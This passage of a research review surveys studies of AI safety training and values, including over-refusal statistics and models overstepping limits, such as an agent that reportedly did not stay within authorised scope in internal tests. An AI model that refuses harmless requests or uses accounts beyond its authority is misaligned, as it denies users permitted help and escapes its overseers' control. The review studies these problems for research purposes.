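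Ordinary safety training can also increase over-refusal, as it did in the small models that Bianchi and colleagues trained. *UpSafe°C* (2025) reports that SFT raised full refusals from 26.2% to 39.9% on difficult but harmless requests from OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal. The paper's method kept them to 30.1%, partly by giving more partial refusals. Full refusals had a median length of 48 characters, compared with 2,227 for partial refusals.

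That distinction matters for the daughter. A model might decline to explain how to crush the tablets until she says which ones they are, but still discuss liquid versions and what to ask the doctor. This is arguably the best answer available, but the *PsychoSafe* evaluation counts partial refusals as refusals, so it would score such an answer to a safe request as a failure.

Matched requests are also a limited test of context. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces a newer set of 340 safe and 240 unsafe requests, some written by removing or changing whatever made the original safe. A careful reader can find the relevant difference in the text of those requests. But the daughter and a poisoner could send the same message. To respond to them differently, a model would need to learn something about the person from earlier messages or by asking a question.

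### The same advice for different people

A fasting plan may be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of difference by scoring the same answers twice, once for a generic user and once for a particular person.

One study used 48 questions about health and money, based on Reddit posts and chosen because anyone might ask them. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, and described each one using 14 facts such as income and debt. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing these profiles. OpenAI's o3 then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on how likely and how severe any harm would be and whether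 the answer contained adequate warnings.

Without a client profile, the judge rated the answers about 5 ("safe"). With the profile of a highly vulnerable client, it rated the same answers about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for all three models, on both health and money. For clients with low vulnerability, the score stayed at 5 or rose towards 6.

This first result shows how much risk an evaluation can miss when evaluators assume an average user. It doesn't show that the models ignored context, because they had no information about who was asking. The second experiment is a better test of the models because the question included one, three or five facts about the client. Scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the judgment made without a profile. Some of that gap may remain because the judge had all 14 facts and the model had at most five.

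It made no significant difference whether the questions included the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they would be most likely to mention. But the two lists were nearly the same. For health questions, an average of 4.5 of the top five facts appeared on both. Kempermann and colleagues didn't validate the judge against human experts, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

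An earlier benchmark, *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025), also found that the models it tested did poorly on user-specific safety, with an average score of 18.6%. It gives the example of an answer that is harmless for most people but could worsen suicidal thoughts in a user with depression.

Both tests used invented users. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied the same scale to real conversations. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. A Gemini model scored each answer by itself, and each conversation got the score of its worst answer. Between 20.6% and 26.3% of the conversations in each country scored 3 or lower, which the researchers call high-risk.

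For 5,657 of these conversations, the user had revealed something relevant about their health or circumstances in an earlier one. The judge scored these again with a profile that included conditions, medicines, mental health and family circumstances:

| Country | High-risk without the profile | High-risk with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| India | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 38.3% | 51.8% |
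| Pakistan | 36.5% | 51.1% |

With the profiles, about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe became high-risk, while fewer than a tenth of the high-risk ones became safe. The change was largest for fitness advice, which had looked fairly safe without the profiles. With them, more than half of the fitness conversations in every country were high-risk.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella conclude that ChatGPT used information about users to personalise its tone and content but not its safety behaviour. In the high-risk cases they examined, the user had usually disclosed the relevant fact, such as an ulcer or an operation, in the same conversation or an earlier one. But the donated histories go back to December 2022, when ChatGPT had no memory of earlier conversations. If a user from that period had disclosed the fact only in an earlier conversation, the profile shows a risk based on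 information the model didn't have.

The judge may also rate advice as riskier whenever it is given a list of someone's illnesses. A control using another user's profile would show how much of the change depends on having the correct person's details. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a concrete problem in each, such as dosage guidance without safeguards or no referral to a doctor. That supports the high-risk label, but the researcher wasn't a clinician checking the scores, and nobody observed whether the advice harmed anyone.

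Among women's health conversations, 11% in Nigeria, 9% in Pakistan and 6% in Brazil were about a dependent rather than the user. In one case, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease. The judge that was given the profiles assessed whether an answer was safe for the user, but when a daughter asks about her mother's medicine, the answer needs to be safe for the mother. Even a complete record of the daughter's health could lack the information needed to judge that.

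### Moral advice that changes with the wording

Suppose the daughter asks, "Should I start hiding Mum's tablets in her food?" and the model says no. Her brother, who already hides them, is away for the week and has left her prepared meals with the tablets in them. If she asks, "Should I stop giving her these?" and the model says no again, it has recommended opposite outcomes for the mother. It may be rejecting whichever option counts as doing something, or just responding to the way the questions are worded.

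Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in the first of four studies in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with 285 people from a representative US sample on 22 moral dilemmas. Nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and the models were more altruistic than the people. The other 13 set the benefits of an act against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people on these, more often favouring doing nothing.

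The second study, with 474 participants, used different wordings of the same choice. Most models tended to answer "no" regardless of which option that supported, while people didn't. The third study found both biases again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models in the first study as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, all now old.

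The fourth study matters most to the critics' argument. It compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, a version fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Since fine-tuning didn't produce these biases in Centaur, something in the chatbot training probably causes them. However, the study covers only one model family and doesn't separate the effect of example answers from that of preference data.

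Maier told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's responses isn't enough to detect such biases. One reason is that annotators who provide preference data usually compare two answers to a single request. Each "no" to the daughter might seem sensible by itself, and the inconsistency appears only when someone puts the two requests side by side. Hiring better annotators wouldn't solve this if they never see both versions.

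In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and a friend can end its suffering. The first question is whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" and then "no", while someone who opposes the killing should give the opposite answers.

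| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Lee and colleagues treat every double "no" as omission bias, but an inconsistent model could produce some of these by chance, along with a similar number of double "yes" answers. Comparing the two columns is therefore more informative. Claude, DeepSeek and GLM clearly leaned towards "no", while Grok and GPT-4o were inconsistent without leaning that way. Cheung and colleagues also tested GPT-4o in their first study, so a model's apparent bias can depend on its version or on the test.

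OMIT also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", because "no" always means doing nothing. The rates are also higher than they would be on a random set of dilemmas, because the researchers kept only dilemmas on which AI personas representing different moral theories disagreed. Across eight other models, the average rate of double "no" answers was 30% on the selected dilemmas and 17% on a random sample.

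Three arguments could justify some of the models' answers that favour inaction, but they don't justify a change of advice that comes only from grammar. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people should judge a bias partly by how well it works in the world. Many moral traditions also hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Finally, in the second version of the deer example, the friend has already made a decision, which someone might reasonably respect.

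In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgments could change when they relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", an irrelevant change. A single set of questions can therefore give a misleading picture of a model's moral views, so Oh and Demberg reject conclusions that earlier researchers had drawn from such tests.

### Values and style in the same choices

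A model that learns from a person's choices can also learn to respond to something irrelevant. For example, a patient might always pick doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that she values making her own decisions, or that she likes family doctors. Both conclusions predict the same choices until she has to choose between a specialist who explains things well and a family doctor who doesn't.

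*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) turns this example into a test. In the first part, a model sees a user repeatedly choose between two AI agents that differ in both a value and a surface feature. For example, the user always picks the agent that avoids harm and uses formal language over the one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The second part swaps the surface features, and the model has to predict whether the user would pick harm avoidance with informal language or justice with formal language.

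The researchers used eleven values, six from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and five from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. They chose twenty pairs of surface features that crowdworkers rated as shallow, fairly neutral and widely applicable, and set the choices in eight fields, including healthcare and finance. Each of the 12,000 test questions came with 5, 20 or 40 earlier choices. They tested nine models: two versions of Gemini 2.0, two of GPT-4o, three of GPT-4.1 and two of Llama 3.

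Averaged across the models, predictions followed the value the user favoured only 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Individual models ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same developer. The rate also varied by value, reaching 51% when the user consistently favoured tradition and 42% for universalism.

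The weights from the earlier discussion of preference data help explain the design. Let w_v be the weight a user gives to the value and w_s the weight they give to the surface feature, and suppose the options differ by one unit on each. The difference in score between the chosen option and the other one is then

- w_v + w_s in the first part, where the two point the same way
- w_v − w_s in the second part, where they point in opposite directions

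The earlier choices show only that the sum is positive. Forty choices provide no more information about the difference than five, so models followed the value about 30% of the time whether they saw few examples or many. The benchmark measures a model's default assumption when two explanations fit the evidence equally well.

So 50% isn't the score of a model that reasons correctly. Style may be a fair guess at why a user chose an assistant, since people often choose a formal or informal one because they like its manner. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value-based choice isn't always reasonable. The percentage also doesn't show how confident the models were, since a model that thought style was only slightly more likely to explain each user's choices could follow style every time.

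There is also no human score for comparison. In one of the studies that validated the questions, people predicted the intended choice 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. In another, people matched the options to their values and features with 98% accuracy. These results show that the options expressed the intended values and features, but not how well people would do on the test itself. Someone could also have good reasons to care about some of the "shallow" features, such as whether an agent adapts its behaviour to the user.

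The follow-up experiments answer part of this objection. When the researchers explicitly instructed the models to generalise from the deeper value, the rate at which they did so rose only from 30% to 33%. Style was no longer a sensible guess, but the models still mostly followed it. They did well when the researchers told them which values the options embodied, so their main difficulty was probably in working out the value from a series of choices rather than in applying it.

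The models in this experiment learned from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights, so it doesn't test RLHF. The value and the surface feature also always appeared together in those examples. Real preference data contain many comparisons where one answer has the value and the other has the surface feature, such as when the more considerate answer is also the plainer one. A reward model can learn from those comparisons if there are enough of them. Still, the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested often favoured jargon and vagueness more than people did, so having some of these comparisons doesn't guarantee that a reward model learns the value. The benchmark also covers no reasoning models and nothing from the GPT-5 generation onwards, so it can't show how today's best models would do.

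### From giving advice to taking action

Many models now work as agents that use tools to search files, send messages or place orders. Suppose the daughter gives an agent access to her email and her mother's pharmacy account and writes, "Sort out Mum's tablets." The agent could order a liquid version, which might help. It could also tell the pharmacy about the mother's dementia, or change a prescription that the mother had chosen to keep.

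Good behaviour in chat may not carry over to this situation. Annotators who compared written answers could reward one that mentioned the mother's consent, but they could not judge whether a model should contact her doctor without asking, or how much a vague instruction authorises it to do. Even within chat, Bianchi and colleagues found that safety training on questions carried over only partly to instructions, and going from writing an answer to using someone's pharmacy account is a much larger change.

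This problem has arisen in practice. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The failure may have come from task training rather than preference data. Developers often train agents on tasks with checkable results, where a model earns its reward by finishing the job. If the checker doesn't penalise using an account the user never mentioned, training can favour a model that uses it. This could happen even if the model had learned from its chat data to respect people's limits. The report alone isn't enough to tell which kind of training was responsible.

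Agents that exceed their authority also fail differently from the older chat models in the study by Cheung and colleagues, which favoured doing nothing. A developer can't assume that a model cautious in conversation will stay cautious once it has tools, and would have to test its behaviour in each setting separately.

### Stronger models and written policies

Defenders of current methods can reply that poor use of context is a limitation of weaker models. A more capable model can use more of what a user has said and take more of the consequences into account. Some developers also have models reason about a written policy before answering, so the response depends less on whether a request resembles a training example.

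The moral dilemmas provide some support. In all three model families where Lee and colleagues compared sizes, the larger model gave fewer double "no" answers. The rate for Llama 3.1 fell from 49% with 8 billion parameters to 11% with 70 billion. Asking eight models to reason step by step cut their average rate of double "no" answers from 30% to 14%. Some of those became double "yes" answers, which rose from 6% to 14%, but consistent answers still rose from 64% to 72%.

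In a variant of the experiment that came closer to reasoning from a policy, the model first stated a general moral principle, without referring to the specific action in the question, and then applied it. This reduced double "no" answers to an average of 21% across the eight models. The smallest Llama model's rate rose to 90%, but the average for the other seven fell from 27% to 11%, about the same as with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Most models could therefore use a principle to make their answers more consistent. However, each model wrote its own principle, so the experiment doesn't show how well models follow one that a developer has written.

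Other forms of reasoning made the models worse. When Lee and colleagues asked the models to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, the rate of double "no" answers rose to 40%. Step-by-step reasoning also lowered the score on the Deep Value Benchmark from 30% to 25%, and the models' explanations often mentioned the surface features. Reasoning seems to help when it leads a model to the relevant consideration, but it can do harm when the model elaborates on an irrelevant one.

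The real health conversations are stronger evidence against the idea that upgrades solve the problem. When each answer was scored without a user profile, the share of answers rated high-risk rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 in all four countries. The pattern remained after Roy Chowdhury and Garimella adjusted for country and type of question, and among people who had used successive models. The researchers suggest that newer models may refuse less and keep people talking for longer.

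Longer conversations alone could also explain some of the increase. Each conversation received the score of its worst answer, so one with twenty answers had more chances to count as high-risk than one with two. People may also have brought harder problems to models they trusted more. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the data, had a lower high-risk share than GPT-5.1 in India and Nigeria, though this is based on relatively few conversations. The histories end in February 2026, so they can't show whether later models have improved.

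A written policy could address part of the daughter's case. It might require the model to ask which tablets are involved before explaining how to crush them, and to mention the wishes of anyone affected who isn't in the conversation. The model would then raise the mother's consent even if no annotator had judged a question like the daughter's. But if a doctor has found that the mother can't decide about her treatment and she still objects, somebody has to judge how much her objection should count. Whoever writes the policy can decide that in advance for every family, or leave it to whatever the model has learned.

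## Comparing trained models with the people they are meant to serve

Pollsters have long asked people about their values, including their views on religion, immigration and duties to parents. Researchers can put the same questions to a model and measure how close its answers are to those of a country or social group. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) developed this method for groups in the United States, and *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended it to other countries.

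### From a survey question to a score

The researchers give the model a multiple-choice question and record the probability it assigns to each answer letter. Santurkar and colleagues leave out the option to refuse and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 100%. The result is a distribution of answers, like the percentages in a poll.

To compare it with the poll, they use the Wasserstein distance, W. This is the smallest total movement that would turn one distribution into the other, where moving 10% of the answers by one step counts as 0.1. With N ordered answers,

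score = 1 − W/(N − 1)

A score of 1 is a perfect match. A score of 0 means the model always gives the answer at one end of the scale and people always give the answer at the other.

Suppose a survey asks whether it is acceptable to hide medicine in the food of a parent with dementia. The groups and the chatbot in this table are invented, and the last row is a model that picks answers at random:

| | Always | Sometimes | Rarely | Never | Score with group A | Score with group B |
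|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1 | 0.73 |
| Group B | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.73 | 1 |
| Chatbot | 0% | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Random answers | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.87 | 0.83 |

When the answers are ordered, W is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. The chatbot's running totals are 0, 0.95 and 1, and group A's are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. So W = 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.55, and the score is 1 − 0.55/3, or about 0.82.

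The chatbot is closer to group A than to group B, and it nearly always gives group A's most common answer. But random answers score closer to both groups than the chatbot's answers do, because a distribution that covers every option is never very far from what people say. Random answers also score closer to group A than to group B, even though they express no view.

Durmus and colleagues use a different measure, based on the Jensen-Shannon distance:

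similarity = 1 − √(½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M))

P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and KL is the same measure of difference that appears in the RLHF objective. This version ignores the order of the answers, so if everyone in a group answers "always", a model that answers "sometimes" gets the same score as one that answers "never". In the example, random answers also score better than the chatbot on this measure.

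### The first results

Santurkar and colleagues asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys. They compared the models' answers with those of the US population and of 60 groups within it. Each group's answers were closer to those of the overall population than any model's were.

The base models were closest to people with moderate views and lower incomes, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, educated and well-off people. But one of the models trained on human feedback, text-davinci-003, matched both liberal and very conservative respondents less well than the earlier base model davinci did. Davinci scored 0.772 with very conservative respondents and 0.774 with liberal ones, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.721, a larger drop for conservatives. One reason is that text-davinci-003 typically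 gave a single option more than 99% of the probability, which lowers a model's score with any group whose members disagree with each other.

Ada, a small OpenAI base model, had the highest scores with every political and income group. It was also the only model that didn't generally improve when the researchers told it which group to imitate. Ada may have scored well because its answers were spread out, as random answers are, and not because it had learned more about what Americans think.

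All nine models matched some groups poorly, including widowed people, people over 65 and those who often attend religious services. Almost none of the annotators for InstructGPT were over 65, which might explain part of the gap. But the base models matched older people poorly as well, so the annotators can't be the only cause.

Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model on 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. Its answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When the questions were in Russian, Chinese or Turkish, its answers still weren't closest to those of people in the countries where these languages are spoken.

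Telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country moved it towards that country's answers, but sometimes much too far. When the researchers asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When they asked how a Russian would answer, the probability rose to 73.9%. Only about 31% of Russians in the survey gave that answer. Another 42.1% said it was acceptable, an answer to which the model gave a probability of 0.5%.

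The researchers were surprised that the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled, in contrast to the shift among OpenAI's models. The pretraining text may have mattered more for Anthropic's model, or the two companies' annotators and instructions may have differed in ways that outsiders can't see.

### Countries, languages and politics since then

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compares several models' portrayals of different countries with survey data on six dimensions of culture. The models portrayed all the countries very similarly, placing them close to the middle of the scale on nearly every dimension. As a group, these portrayals differed markedly from the survey results.

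If a model portrays every country as average, the countries that really are near the average will appear well represented, which complicates any ranking of countries by how well models represent them. The researchers therefore also accounted for how far a model's portrayal of each country departs from the global average. They found that using a matching language usually improved the result, which is more encouraging than what Durmus and colleagues found.

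The language of a question can also affect whether a model answers at all. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Google's Bard, now called Gemini, declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. A score that leaves out refusals would miss this difference, which could matter more to a Russian user than a small shift in opinion.

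On politics, the same review reports that most larger models lean slightly left on average, but the lean varies by issue. A model may be further right on immigration and further left on reproductive rights. Santurkar and colleagues had already found that two OpenAI models with generally liberal answers were closer to conservatives on religion.

Ghosh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Buyl and colleagues, who tested 19 models and found that they reflect the ideologies of their creators. The finding doesn't show which stage of training is responsible. A developer's country, the language of its data, the people it hires and the laws it must follow tend to go together, so comparing companies can't easily separate their effects.

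Most of these studies use multiple-choice questions, but Zhang and colleagues found the lean toward secular and self-expression values in written answers to everyday requests. This makes it less likely that such leanings are only a product of the survey format.

### Whose answers reward models score highly

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the method to seven open reward models. A reward model doesn't choose an answer, so Elle had it score every possible answer to a question and turned the scores into a distribution:

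P(answer) = e^(r(answer)) / (sum of e^r over all the answers)

Elle compared these distributions with people's answers to 493 of the American survey questions and with the ratings in PRISM. On PRISM, the reward models' similarity to all respondents combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. Scores varied more between reward models than between groups of respondents.

The reward models were fairly similar in which groups they matched best and worst. On the American survey, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means that the groups fall in the same order for both models. The best-matched groups included people from the South, people with less formal education and people with incomes below $30,000. Some religious groups and people at the political extremes were among the worst matched.

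This is almost the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's tuned models, and closer to what they found for base models. Elle takes the stable order as a sign that reward models consistently favour some groups' opinions. But reward models could also produce a stable order without favouring the same opinions. A reward model that gives all the answers similar scores has a nearly flat distribution, so it will best match the groups whose opinions are most evenly spread. People at either political extreme probably agree with one another more than moderates do, which would put them near the bottom. A comparison with random answers would help show how much of the order this explains.

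The stereotype tests avoid this problem because they depend only on which answer scores highest. In one test, the reward model scores three continuations of a sentence. After "He is an Arab from the Middle East", for example, one option describes him as a likely terrorist, another describes him as a pacifist, and the third is about a dog. Two reward models, UltraRM and LLM-Blender, tended to score the stereotype highest. Three others showed no clear preference, even though one option was always absurd.

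Another test includes questions such as whether a Muslim or a Christian man planted a bomb, sometimes without enough information to tell. UltraRM did well, but two other reward models tended to favour the stereotyped answer. One of these, Beaver, never gave "unknown" the highest score. All the reward models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups. Results vary so much between reward models and tests that a developer would have to check the reward model it planned to use.

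Elle then tested whether reward models would match a group better when given a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or an earlier question and answer about it. The added text had small effects, and most reward models matched the groups better without it. On the stereotype test, it made Beaver and LLM-Blender more likely to reward stereotypes and one other model less likely to.

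These reward models date from 2023, and Elle ran most of the tests in 2024. Developers build reward models to judge replies to users, so a bare survey option is an unusual input. Elle also didn't train any chatbots with these models, so the study can't show how much of the bias would reach a finished assistant.

### Whether post-training narrows the range of views

Text-davinci-003's near-certain answers suggest that post-training may narrow the views a model expresses. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Pretraining, unlike preference training, rewards a model for giving each continuation as often as it appears in the text, so if people are divided on a question, the pretrained model's answers should be too.

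The formula for the trained model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose people split 60 to 40 between two views, and both the base model's answers and the annotators' choices match that split. The reward gap between the two views is then ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Even if no annotator is biased, the trained model in the exact solution gives the majority view 77% of the time at λ = 0.5 and almost 99% at λ = 0.1.

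To test the idea, Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on the questions collected by Durmus and colleagues. These are the Jensen-Shannon distances from Americans' answers, so a lower number means a closer match:

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

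The distances from Japanese and German answers also increased in every case. The only later version that was closer to people was GPT-3's, on a personality questionnaire. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about the GPT-3 comparison because they couldn't confirm that the earlier version was the base model for the later one.

The post-trained models' answers also had lower entropy, meaning they put more of their probability on fewer options. This is good evidence of narrowing in multiple-choice tests, but weaker evidence that base models represent people better, because spreading probability across the options improves the score even if a model has learned nothing about the population.

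Later work found a similar pattern using slightly different tests. When Zhang and colleagues sampled several answers from one model, the answers usually took the same side. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models simulated the positions of 277 professional philosophers and produced agreement on questions where the philosophers disagree. Neither result compares a model before and after post-training, so some of this uniformity could predate post-training.

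A good reply to the whole complaint is that an assistant doesn't need to reproduce the spread of public opinion. If 40% of people think that hiding medicine is never acceptable, nobody would want a chatbot to tell four daughters in ten never to do it and help the other six, because the answer each daughter got would depend on luck rather than on anything about her mother.

Sorensen and colleagues accept much of this. They describe matching a population's spread of opinions as only one of three kinds of pluralism, useful mainly for simulating or studying a population, and they note that it would make a model repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. A model can also be steerable, meaning it faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request, or "Overton pluralistic", meaning it presents all the reasonable views in a single answer. (The Overton window is the range of ideas the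 public considers acceptable.) *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), which does try to match a population's spread, grants that the other kinds may be equally valuable in other settings. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that researchers should move from matching the spread to presenting the range of views.

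According to work cited in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, ordinary post-training is compatible with this aim, because longer chatbot answers typically include a few different perspectives. A multiple-choice test can't detect that, because a model might give one option a probability of 99% and still write the daughter a balanced answer.

But the reply assumes that post-trained models write such answers. Sorensen and colleagues point out that whether they do depends on what annotators reward, and people tend to prefer assertive answers. Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. A model that presents three secular reasons but leaves out a family's religious ones is still not pluralistic.

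### Changing the form of the question

A survey score means little if it changes when a researcher reverses the order of the answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They listed the options in ascending or descending order and asked for either a number or the full text of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries (0.114).

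Results were similarly unstable in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist, and the models rated the letters or chose between them. When the models had to give reasons before rating a letter, the results changed significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions.

Telling the models which country to imitate worked badly. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. After the researchers optimised the prompt with software, the models' answers were still almost twice as far away. So a survey of one country was a better guide to another country's opinions than a model told to represent that other country.

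The clearest example concerns a claim that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. The claim came from a test that made the model choose between saving people in one country and people in another. Khan and colleagues also found that GPT-4o favoured some countries when it was forced to choose, but when they added a "no preference" option, it picked that option every time.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent ranking may be a product of the question. That seems a fair criticism of the original claim, but an answer of "no preference" doesn't prove that the model would treat people equally. Post-training may have taught it to choose the neutral option when a question mentions the value of lives, while some bias still affects its answers to less obvious questions. Khan and colleagues also say that their work doesn't make such tests fundamentally invalid.

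In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave models 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics and checked whether the answers stayed similar across paraphrases, related questions, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations into English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The models were relatively consistent in all four respects.

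The two studies are partly compatible because Moore and colleagues mostly changed the wording or the language, while Khan and colleagues changed the order of the options, the scale and the task. A model can give the same answer to a reworded question and still favour whichever option comes first. Models were also more consistent about uncontroversial subjects such as Thanksgiving than about controversial ones such as euthanasia, so a high average can hide instability on the subjects people most want to compare.

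Moore and colleagues also found that base models were more consistent than fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models' consistency varied by topic, as it did for the 165 people in the study. This doesn't fit well with the idea that post-training simply gives a model fixed opinions. Post-training may make each answer more confident without making the answers consistent with each other.

Consistency across languages isn't always desirable either. A model that gives the same answer in English and Japanese passes the test by Moore and colleagues, but if most people in Japan hold a different view, it also shows the pattern that Durmus and colleagues criticised.

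### What agreement with a survey can show

Findings that appear under several methods deserve the most trust. Post-trained models from several developers tend to put most of their probability on one answer, on both American and international surveys. In English, models lean towards Western and secular opinion in both survey answers and ordinary written ones. Durmus et al. and Khan et al. both found that telling a model to represent a country doesn't reliably produce that country's opinions.

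Exact rankings are much less reliable. If reversing the options can move an answer further than the typical difference between countries, a small gap between two countries' scores means little, and so does a model's "view" on a single question. Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with different prompts and answer orders, but they averaged over far more questions and tested older models. They describe their scores as a way to find groups that a model misrepresents, and warn developers not to optimise for the scores.

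That warning is sensible, because a model can score well without respecting people's values, either by answering at random or by copying a population's prejudices. Even real agreement doesn't show why a model gives an answer. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how models make decisions on behalf of organisations with different policies. In one area, models reached similar accuracy even though their reasoning followed the organisation's values to very different degrees.

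A good score isn't necessary either. A nurse can respect a patient's wishes without sharing her opinions. Similarly, a model might do well at asking what the mother has said and explaining who can decide for her, whichever answer it picks in a survey. A survey, like preference data, may also leave out the mother, so a model could match the national figures exactly and still reflect only what other people think should happen to her.

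## Changes to the data and to the target of training

A developer who wanted to handle the daughter's question better could recruit different people to judge answers, ask them for more than a choice between answers, or train on written principles. It could also decide that preferences are the wrong target for training. Two other changes, already discussed, are to offer more varied candidate answers, as in Community Alignment, and to use rewards that differ between groups.

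### Ratings from different groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how much a model changes when different people supply the feedback. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness on five-point scales. All the requests concerned gender, so differences in topic couldn't explain differences between groups.

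An old, uncensored open model wrote the answers. According to the paper's extended version (2025), it was sometimes told to answer as, for example, a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Some of the answers were crude or violent, so the ratings are weak evidence of how people would choose between two polite, similarly good answers. Only 46 participants were over 60.

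Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These figures come from a regression for ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating, not the size of the difference in scores.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's. Models showed more emotional awareness when trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and when trained on white participants' ratings than on Black participants'. The differences were about 3 to 5 percentage points.

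Using GPT-4o-mini to measure these outcomes is a problem when the question is whose standard to use. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than white participants did. The models trained on Black participants' ratings may be worse at recognising feelings, or they may show awareness in ways that GPT-4o-mini's scores miss. Human experts agreed with those scores 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whether Black participants would have agreed.

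How the researchers combined the ratings made a bigger difference than whose ratings they used. About three people had rated each answer, and the researchers tried five ways of handling their disagreements:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
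| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

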